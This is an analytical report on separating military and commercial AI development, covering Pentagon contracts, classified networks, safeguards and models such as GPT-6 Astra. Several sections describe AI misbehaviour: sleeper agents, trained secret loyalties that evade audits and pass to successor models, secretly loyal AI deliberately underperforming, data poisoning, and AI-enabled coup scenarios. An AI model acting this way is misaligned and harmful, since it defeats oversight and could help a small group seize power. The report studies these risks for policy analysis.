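# Separating military and commercial AI development: does it reduce misuse or move it?

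## How military and commercial AI development are connected today

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence reports, plan operations, probe computer networks, identify targets and fill in travel forms. A state can buy this AI from the companies that sell AI to the public, or it can have a separate institution under defence or intelligence authority build it, with its own researchers, computers and models. The United States has mostly bought from companies, so a military headquarters can use a version of the same model that helps a student with an essay.

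Whether to separate military and commercial AI development matters because many different people could use the same capabilities to do harm. Misuse here means the deliberate use of AI by people to do serious, illegitimate harm, such as when a criminal group uses it to break into a hospital's computers or an official has it read political opponents' messages. Moving military work out of commercial AI companies might make such harm rarer, or it might only change who can do it.

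### How a frontier model is made and delivered

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describes them as the most advanced "foundation models", which developers train on large datasets and which can serve many purposes. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are commercial developers that train frontier models and sell access to them.

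A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that does arithmetic with them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. The developer then runs the model over an enormous body of text and computer code, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a passage. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that did come next, its error at that point is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Software shifts the weights slightly to lower the average error and repeats this an immense number of times.

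The product of this first stage is a base model. It has learned a good deal of chemistry, programming and military history, but it only continues text and does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. The developer teaches it to do both through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material such as example answers, graded attempts and tasks with a checkable result. One base model can be fine-tuned into several products that behave quite differently. For example, a public chatbot and a military assistant may have nearly the same capabilities but differ in which requests they accept.

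Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with prohibited acts. Some are refusals trained into the model's weights. Others operate outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers, and staff monitor accounts and decide who gets access. A vendor restriction, by contrast, is a limit on use that the developer writes into its contract or usage policy. It has no technical force, so it binds only customers who respect it or fear the legal consequences.

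How much of this protection remains after delivery depends on who has the weights, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as add them. Most leading developers keep their weights and sell access through the cloud. The model runs in a data centre, and the developer can screen requests and answers, change the model or cut the customer off. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these controls. In intermediate cases, a developer installs its model in a customer's own data centre or on a device in the field ("edge" deployment).

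### Classified networks

Cloud delivery is harder for military customers because much of their information is not allowed on the public internet. According to DW, the US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) keeps such material on separate networks. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* distinguishes NIPRNet, which is unclassified and connected to the internet, from SIPRNet, which carries classified information, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they are cut off from outside networks.

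The Pentagon uses a parallel scale of Impact Levels for cloud services. Level 5 is the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*).

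Isolation reduces a developer's control over its own product but does not eliminate it. Employees without a security clearance cannot see the traffic, and updates must be transferred into the isolated system before they take effect. In litigation over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

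### The contracts of July 2025

Commercial frontier models reached classified American networks before the present contracts existed. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy them there. The larger programme began on 14 July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office described its policy as "commercial-first" and said the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the contracts ran for two years. The Pentagon may pay up to $800 million in total, but the ceilings don't show how much it has spent.

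The announcement left out most of what the companies had agreed to do. A freedom-of-information lawsuit later forced the release of more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the contracts called for prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks.

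All four agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets drawn from military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on Pentagon strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, forecast risks, and send engineers and policy experts to join simulated crises. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

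That goes well beyond buying off-the-shelf software, because a supplier that learns what its military customer needs and refines its models accordingly is doing part of the customer's research and development. It is less clear how much this refinement affects the models that the public uses. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports OpenAI's assurance that it will not train its public or commercial models on data from its unclassified military service. That assurance covers what soldiers and officials type into the service, but it does not obviously cover what engineers learn in briefings.

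### From prototypes to classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend the prototype agreements to its classified networks, on terms that would allow any lawful use. Anthropic held out for bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it. OpenAI signed at the end of February.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that permits "all lawful purposes" and then lists the company's protections. OpenAI says it hosts the model only in the cloud, hands over no version without safety training, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and keeps its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. Two days later, it added that its services would not go to military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency without a new agreement. OpenAI also argues that cloud hosting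 rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. This argument works for a drone that has lost its radio link, but works less well for a weapon that can stay in contact with a distant server.

The released documents confirm only part of this account. The Intercept found that an amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but little can be concluded from this because the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified use.

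*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which bears directly on fine-tuning. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told the reporter that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the commercial model's capabilities with fewer of its refusals.

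On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (Harris and Cho list xAI, the developer of the Grok models, instead of SpaceX.) The Pentagon did not disclose prices or say when the models would arrive, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details. The announcement is therefore stronger evidence of the Pentagon's plans than of what its networks were running that spring.

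The Pentagon did not list what each company would deliver. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, sorted the suppliers into makers of open-source models, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reflection is a start-up that makes open-source AI. NVIDIA designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models, and it also publishes some models. Oracle (2026) described its role as deploying AI capabilities on classified cloud networks.

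| Company | Main product | July 2025 contract | On GenAI.mil (unclassified) | May 2026 agreement (classified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models | Yes | From December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its models | Yes | From August 2026 | Yes, after its own deal in February |
| SpaceX / xAI | Grok models | Yes, as xAI | From August 2026 | Yes, as SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Claude models | Yes | Planned, then dropped | No |
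| Reflection | Open-source models | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Chips, some open models | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Michael said the Pentagon had so many suppliers because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". A buyer with several sources can replace a company that insists on unwelcome terms. Open-source models reduce this reliance further. If the Pentagon runs a copy of published weights on its own machines, the original developer can't update a classifier or withdraw access, and the Pentagon can fine-tune the copy as it likes. This gives the military almost as much control over a commercially developed model as it would have over its own.

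### Changes since May 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million personnel had used it, according to the War Department. OpenAI had announced in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would be added, but it did not go live until 31 August, the same day as Grok.

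The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok stay close to the commercial originals. The Department of War presented ChatGPT Mil as bringing "a familiar commercial experience" into a secure setting, for use in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Grok for Government offers a choice of reasoning modes and customisable workspaces. Both work at Impact Level 5, which is below the level used for classified networks.

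Claude is no longer supplied to the Pentagon. A spokesperson told MeriTalk in the autumn that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). OpenAI has kept its public limits on military use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI principles from July 2026 under which the company's contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions.

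Military staff also build their own AI tools on top of what companies supply. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that works alongside units and makes software for them using GenAI.mil and other platforms. The task force's leader says one tool cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. In the United States, then, companies generally train the frontier models, and military institutions adapt them, connect them to military data and use them.

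### Arrangements in other states

France is closer than some other states to having a separate institution for military AI. Its armed forces ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, and the agency develops systems in-house. But the ministry also works with the French commercial developer Mistral AI.

American technology companies quietly helped Israel track targets during its war in Gaza and Lebanon, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. The number of civilians killed rose sharply in the same war, and the article reports fears, rather than evidence, that the tools contributed. The Chinese government's stated policy of military-civil fusion is to join civilian and military technology as closely as it can.

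### Two positions on separation

A state with an arrangement like the American one could instead bar commercial developers from military work and give that work to an institution that trains or adapts models only for the armed forces. People who expect this to reduce misuse think it would lower the total expected harm from companies, the military and anyone who might steal from either. They argue that commercial developers would have no reason to build dangerous military capabilities into products that millions of people can reach, and that no company would both control a mass-market model and have a role inside the military.

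The opposing view is that separation only moves misuse. The capabilities would still exist, but in an institution that is secretive by default, where no outside company could refuse a request, screen usage or end the contract. Fewer outsiders might be able to misuse military AI, but the officials who control it could misuse it more easily, and the total expected harm would stay about the same.

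## What it means for the two institutions to be separate

A state that tries to separate military and commercial AI development has at least six decisions to make, though people on both sides of the argument tend to speak of separation as one: who has legal authority over military AI, who pays for it, who works on it, whose research and models go into it, whose computers it runs on, and who keeps it secure. On each of these, the two institutions are separate if a decision or failure in one doesn't carry over to the other, and joined if it carries over directly. Many real cases fall in between.

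### The six dimensions

Legal authority is the power to decide what the AI is for and who may use it. A military institution takes orders through a chain of command, while a commercial developer chooses its own customers and terms within the law. But the law may also give the state considerable power over the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful use" of its models. If the company refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel private firms to produce for national defence. Under a law like that, even a developer with no military contracts is not wholly outside military authority.

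Funding is separate if commercial money doesn't pay for military AI and military money doesn't pay commercial developers. A military organization can have its own AI budget and still spend it on commercial AI. Cyber Command, the American headquarters for military operations in computer networks, got its first dedicated AI money in 2026 and, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), is using it to pilot commercial AI. Public money can also fund technology that a company owns. Taxpayers paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US military uses for targeting, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

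Whether the two institutions have separate staff depends on people's careers as well as their current jobs. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast. Cameron Stanley and members of his team moved in the other direction, from the private sector to running the Pentagon's AI office, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Two institutions can share no employees at any given time and still exchange many over a few years.

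The two institutions' research and models are connected if both build on the same base model or share unpublished methods. A flaw from the base model's training will appear in both institutions' models, even if they share no employees, computers or money.

Computing means the chips, data centres and networks on which models are trained and run. One company can make a model and another can host it. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platforms and cloud services. A rule that barred only AI developers from military work would still let a cloud company like Amazon Web Services serve both the military and commercial developers.

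Security covers vetting people, guarding model weights and looking for weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing commercial models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency wants access to all of them. If it gets that access, a military institution will examine models from companies that may have no military customers.

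Most arrangements are separate in some ways and joined in others. NASA had civilian leadership and its own budget from the start, but its first astronauts were military pilots who flew on converted missiles. For ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI supplies the model and the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment around it, which involves finding the computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and compiling data for the model to use. The NSA then looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out, according to a former defence official in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). So the Pentagon does much of the security work and has some control over the computing, but it depends on a commercial developer for the model.

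### From one state project to full separation

The least separate arrangement is a single state project, in which one public body makes frontier models for both soldiers and civilians. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar role in nuclear technology, running both weapons production and civilian research.

A state can instead leave development to companies and buy what they sell to everyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, its business product, which has a federal security authorisation. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack.

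A company can also make a dedicated military version, such as ChatGPT Mil. Some versions are much more specialised. In Nextgov/FCW's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), OpenAI's head of national security policy described the company's work on nuclear weapons safety for the US national laboratories. The company built tools around smaller, highly sensitive datasets, using a model that does not need access to anything outside a secure perimeter.

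A military institution can also adapt a commercial base model. It needs the weights for this, but not necessarily a contract. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss. Grogan points out that a government agency can use them without any relationship with OpenAI.

A military institution that trains its own model starts from random weights and pays for the whole process. France's AMIAD is a partial example, since it develops systems in-house while its ministry also works with Mistral. Full separation would also require the institution to have its own data centres and chip supply, a security system that commercial developers do not rely on, and researchers who neither come from those companies nor leave to join them.

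| Arrangement | Legal authority | Funding | Staff | Research and models | Computing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state project for everything | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Companies serve the military under contract | Partly separate | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| A company makes a dedicated military version | Partly separate | Joined | Partly separate | Joined | Partly separate | Partly separate |
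| A military institution adapts a commercial base model | Separate | Partly separate | Partly separate | Partly separate | Partly separate | Partly separate |
| A military institution trains its own model | Separate | Separate | Partly separate | Separate | Partly separate | Partly separate |
| Full separation | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

These marks are judgements about a typical version of each arrangement. Legal authority is only partly separate under a contract because commanders decide on the operation while the company decides what its product allows. Staff and computing are only partly separate when a military institution trains its own model, because it would probably hire people from the AI companies and buy the same chips. The details could change several of these marks. For example, a military institution that adapted a model in a rented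 commercial data centre would be much less separate than one that did the same work in its own.

The lower rows are more separate, but they aren't necessarily safer or cheaper. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data that models learn from and process into intelligence. They accept that this will be inefficient and expensive at first. They think the state should separate the dimensions on which dependence does the most damage and leave some of the others joined, rather than break fully from commercial technology.

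### Boundaries inside universities and companies

Some separation is possible without the state creating a new institution. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose that universities and companies draw the boundary themselves. Each would publish its own guidelines for keeping civilian AI research independent, disclose its military funding and affiliations, and commit to separating civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money. Universities would let students and junior researchers into classified work only through a clear opt-in process. They might also set up boards to review the military implications of AI projects, like those that already review biosafety and research on human subjects.

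Their main concern is the freedom of civilian research. When military and civilian work share a department, national security interests may affect what researchers can publish, whom the department can hire and which foreign partners it can work with. They also worry that rapid militarisation encourages institutions to deploy models too early, particularly in classified settings where outsiders can't see the results. Sharing infrastructure may also put it in physical danger, because under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre or model that military and civilian institutions both use.

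The proposal covers four of the six dimensions. It does not separate legal authority, because one university president or chief executive could still run both halves, and it does not give the two halves separate security. It is also voluntary. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that such declarations were once common and that many institutions have quietly moved away from them, which is a reason to doubt that institutions would keep new ones when offered a large defence contract. They defend the flexibility by arguing that no single policy could suit every sector and country.

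The commitment to separate models would be the hardest for a frontier developer to keep. OpenAI already publishes principles for its military work and could disclose its military income fairly easily. To separate the models, it would have to stop selling close variants of the public ChatGPT to the Pentagon, or train a second frontier model from scratch.

### Are commercial and military AI already diverging?

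Grogan argues that commercial AI and national security AI are separating permanently, with different data and different rules, though nobody planned it. He also argues that the classified systems will be more capable than the commercial ones. His paper is a single-author preprint covering events up to 9 March 2026, so his argument can be checked against events in the following months.

He emphasizes the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which he interprets as the state asserting control over a strategic technology, but he says his argument doesn't depend on how Anthropic's lawsuits turn out. In the rulings so far, a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

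The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other companies' commercial models. In September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the transition on classified systems was complete and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael wanted several suppliers partly because the leading developer changes often, which is also a reason for the Pentagon to stay close to the commercial frontier.

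Grogan's point about staff is stronger in principle. The government grants security clearances to individuals after long background checks, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad who may not qualify. He concludes that the companies could not adapt without years of reorganisation. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggests that a company could instead have some of its engineers cleared without reorganising the rest of the company. Grogan himself notes that Claude was available in Amazon's secret and top-secret cloud regions as early as November 2024.

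Grogan's best argument is about data. Intelligence agencies hold decades of satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from human sources, and no company can train a public model on them. A model fine-tuned on this material might do things that no public model can. But Grogan doesn't identify such a model, and he says that these systems will stay off public benchmarks, so the claim is very hard to check. The public record might look much the same whether or not a classified model was ahead of the commercial ones.

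In several of Grogan's other examples, the two sides join. Claude was built into the Maven system, which suggested and prioritised targets in the opening phase of the American campaign in Iran. The gpt-oss models could give the military control of the weights, but a commercial developer trained them. When SpaceX bought xAI in February, Grok became part of a company with both military launch contracts and a social network used by hundreds of millions of people. Grogan calls this the national security track "asserting itself", and adds that the traditional boundary between the two sides "is dissolving further".

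Later events are also evidence against a divergence between military and commercial models. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The intelligence agency had therefore been using a commercial model. In November, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office, and Stanley spoke of "sovereign superintelligence". But existing programmes continued unchanged, including GenAI.mil with its commercial models, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

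One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's impression of unclassified tools, but it is the opposite of what Grogan's prediction about capability implies. The record up to November 2026 supports Grogan on legal authority, where the state has insisted on its own rules, and on data, where it keeps material that companies can't use, but not on models, funding or staff.

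### GPT-6 Astra and where to draw the line

A state that wants two institutions still has to decide which work belongs to each. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells commercially, makes this difficult. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

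A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These are the company's own results, and OpenAI doesn't give ordinary customers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. But a military cyber unit would plainly want a model that can do this. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra,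 calling it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

The state could draw the line by capability and reserve any model at the Critical level for the military institution. The public would then have no access to Astra, even for essays and spreadsheets, because OpenAI cannot remove its cyber skill and sell the rest. Civilian defenders would lose access too. The rule would also come too late to keep the weights from a commercial developer, since OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical only after training it. And the rule would miss models just below the threshold. OpenAI did not class any GPT-5.6 model as Critical, yet one was involved in a real attack that summer.

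Dividing the institutions by customer is easier to administer. Armed forces would get their AI from the military institution, and everyone else would buy from companies. Most proposals for separate institutions imply this division, but it would leave Astra's capabilities on the commercial market, where a criminal can pose as an ordinary customer. It would also separate people who do the same job. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving advanced cyber models to both NATO, a military alliance, and ENISA, the European Union's civilian cybersecurity agency. Both use the models to protect their own networks, but under a customer rule NATO would have to get its models from the military institution instead. The rule also wouldn't easily stop an official from paying for a chatbot at home.

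OpenAI's current policy relies heavily on purpose. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Of the three lines, purpose comes closest to what people mean by misuse, because it depends on what someone is trying to do.

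It is hard to separate the two institutions by purpose because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in November NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. OpenAI says the agents were for "cyber operations", a term that can cover both attack and defence. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in a router manufacturer's software, tested the flaws on real systems and told the manufacturer, which fixed them. A spy agency could have found and tested the same flaws, then kept them secret. To enforce a line based on purpose, someone has to see how the model's results are used, and on a classified network that is usually the military itself.

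## Kinds of misuse, and how to tell reduction from relocation

Separating military and commercial AI development could stop one person from misusing AI and make it easier for another. If a state took military work away from OpenAI, a criminal could still buy a ChatGPT subscription, and a general who wanted to read journalists' messages might get more help from a military institution than from a company. Anyone who claims that separation reduces misuse therefore has to say whose misuse they mean and how much harm it could do.

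### Who could misuse AI

Heads of state and military commanders can misuse AI by giving orders. They might have it track political opponents, censor the press or help them take power they have no right to. Large-scale repression used to need many willing people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that AI could let an ever smaller group monitor and control a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens.

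A company's executives can use a model before anyone outside has seen it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies run internally, describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next system with a few trusted researchers. Without oversight, members of this group could use it to gain power for themselves.

Insiders are the other people with authorised access in either institution, such as an engineer who copies the weights or an analyst who uses a surveillance tool to follow a former partner. Their employers usually want to catch them. Far fewer people have the job of catching an organisation's leaders, so it makes sense to count leaders separately.

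Thieves and foreign intelligence services have no authorised access, so they break in or recruit an insider. If they get the weights, they can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers are in the weakest position to misuse the model because they face all the developer's safeguards and can lose their accounts. But there are millions of them, and the developer knows very little about what most of them intend.

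*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers attacks that corrupt a model's training data. The attacker could be a foreign power, a company employee, a misaligned AI system, or several of these working together. Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, whereas misalignment, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines it, means that a model's goals and behaviour deviate from what its developers or deployers intended.

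### Unlawful use and contested lawful use

Some misuses of AI are illegal, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or staging a military coup. Other uses may be lawful even though many people think they are wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was largely about the second kind.

The law can also lag behind what AI makes possible. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that training a hidden loyalty into a model may not be illegal. In one of its scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, so the AI would build such a loyalty into the next model if management asked. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first, and the courts permit it.

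Harm has to be illegitimate to count as misuse, and people disagree about what is legitimate. No calculation can settle that disagreement, but an analyst can calculate the effect of separation twice, once counting contested lawful uses as misuse and once leaving them out. If separation looks good in only one version, the dispute over separation is at least partly about what the state should be allowed to do, not only who should build its AI. Vendor restrictions matter more when contested uses count as misuse, because those restrictions are often the only limits on such uses.

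### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A single company might be able to run millions of copies of such an AI. The models that existed when the report came out in April 2025 were far less capable.

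Rulers need soldiers to carry out a coup, civil servants to run the ministries afterwards, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. Forethought identifies three risk factors that could make their refusal matter less.

**AI loyal to institutional leaders.** Suppose tensions with a rival are rising and the armed forces start replacing soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The head of state, who is formally the commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should prevail if the two conflict. Later he gives an unlawful order, and the robots carry it out. This can happen even if the loyalty is openly known and nobody is planning a coup when the armed forces buy the robots.

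**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. In Forethought's main example, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually the armed forces buy AI from the company, or defence contractors use its models to design weapons, and the loyalty gets into military systems. Inspections at purchase may come too late, because by then the company's own AI could be working hard to help the product pass.

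**Exclusive access to leading capabilities.** A few people might also gain access to much more powerful AI than anyone else has. There could be fewer leading developers because training costs keep rising, because one company automates AI research and pulls ahead, or because a government merges the projects for security. The remaining developers would probably keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many of their own staff, but a chief executive or senior official might be exempt. That person could use the AI to hack the military's existing autonomous weapons, or to design new ones and build them in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. They could also use it to write propaganda and find loopholes in the constitution to help with an ordinary political takeover.

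These risk factors can reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI for research could use it to insert secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Secretly loyal AI could in turn deliberately perform worse for everyone except that executive.

Separation also affects these risks differently. Openly loyal AI is a danger inside the military no matter who trained it. A secret loyalty can pass from a company to the military in a model that both use. Exclusive access is a danger wherever the leading model is, and Forethought thinks it is worst if there is only one frontier project. Nobody outside that project would have the expertise to audit its models, and the government and armed forces would depend on it. A second institution could help if it were skilled enough to inspect the first one's work.

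### How much of this is evidence?

History supports the premise that coups depend on people. Mature democracies rarely have military coups. Forethought cites scholarship that attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A small force can still carry out a coup if the rest of the military stands aside. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. These cases are much weaker evidence about a large democracy with several armed services, where other units would have to stand aside for a force of machines.

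Some experimental evidence supports the concern about secret loyalties. Before Forethought's report, researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, says that people can already train secret loyalties into models with published weights, and that these loyalties can evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That may not have been deliberate, and looking up someone's opinions is much less serious than helping them take power.

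Such loyalties range from simple to sophisticated. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that a simple one responds to a particular trigger with a preset action, while a sophisticated one leaves the model to judge when and how to help. *AI Integrity* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that simple triggers are already feasible and that the models of June 2026 lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, though models might soon gain these. Forethought's chain from one generation to the next probably needs the sophisticated kind, because the loyalty would have to survive further training and tests that its creator didn't foresee.

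The evidence on exclusive access is mixed. Developers use their models internally for months before release, and some employees get versions with few refusals. Forethought expected companies to keep advanced hacking capabilities from the public, and OpenAI did at first limit the use of GPT-6 Astra for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. But access to near-frontier AI had also been spreading. According to data Forethought cites from the research group Epoch AI, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did so afterwards. Forethought accepts that theft and cheaper training methods could spread capabilities further, but thinks the reasons to expect concentration are stronger.

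That judgement depends heavily on how fast AI would improve once it can do AI research by itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in four months. This is a forecast, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research. If it happened, a company four months ahead of its competitors would lead them by about as much as ChatGPT led GPT-2, an OpenAI model from about three years earlier. If progress were much slower, competitors would have time to catch up and exclusive access would be less dangerous.

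### Adding up the expected harm

To compare two arrangements, one can estimate the chance that someone successfully misuses each institution's AI over some period, and how much harm they would do. The expected harm *E* is the sum over all the institutions:

*E* = *p*₁*H*₁ + *p*₂*H*₂ + …

Here *p* is an institution's chance of successful misuse and *H* is the harm if it happens. Separation reduces misuse if *E* falls, and relocates it if *E* stays about the same while the harm moves from one institution to another.

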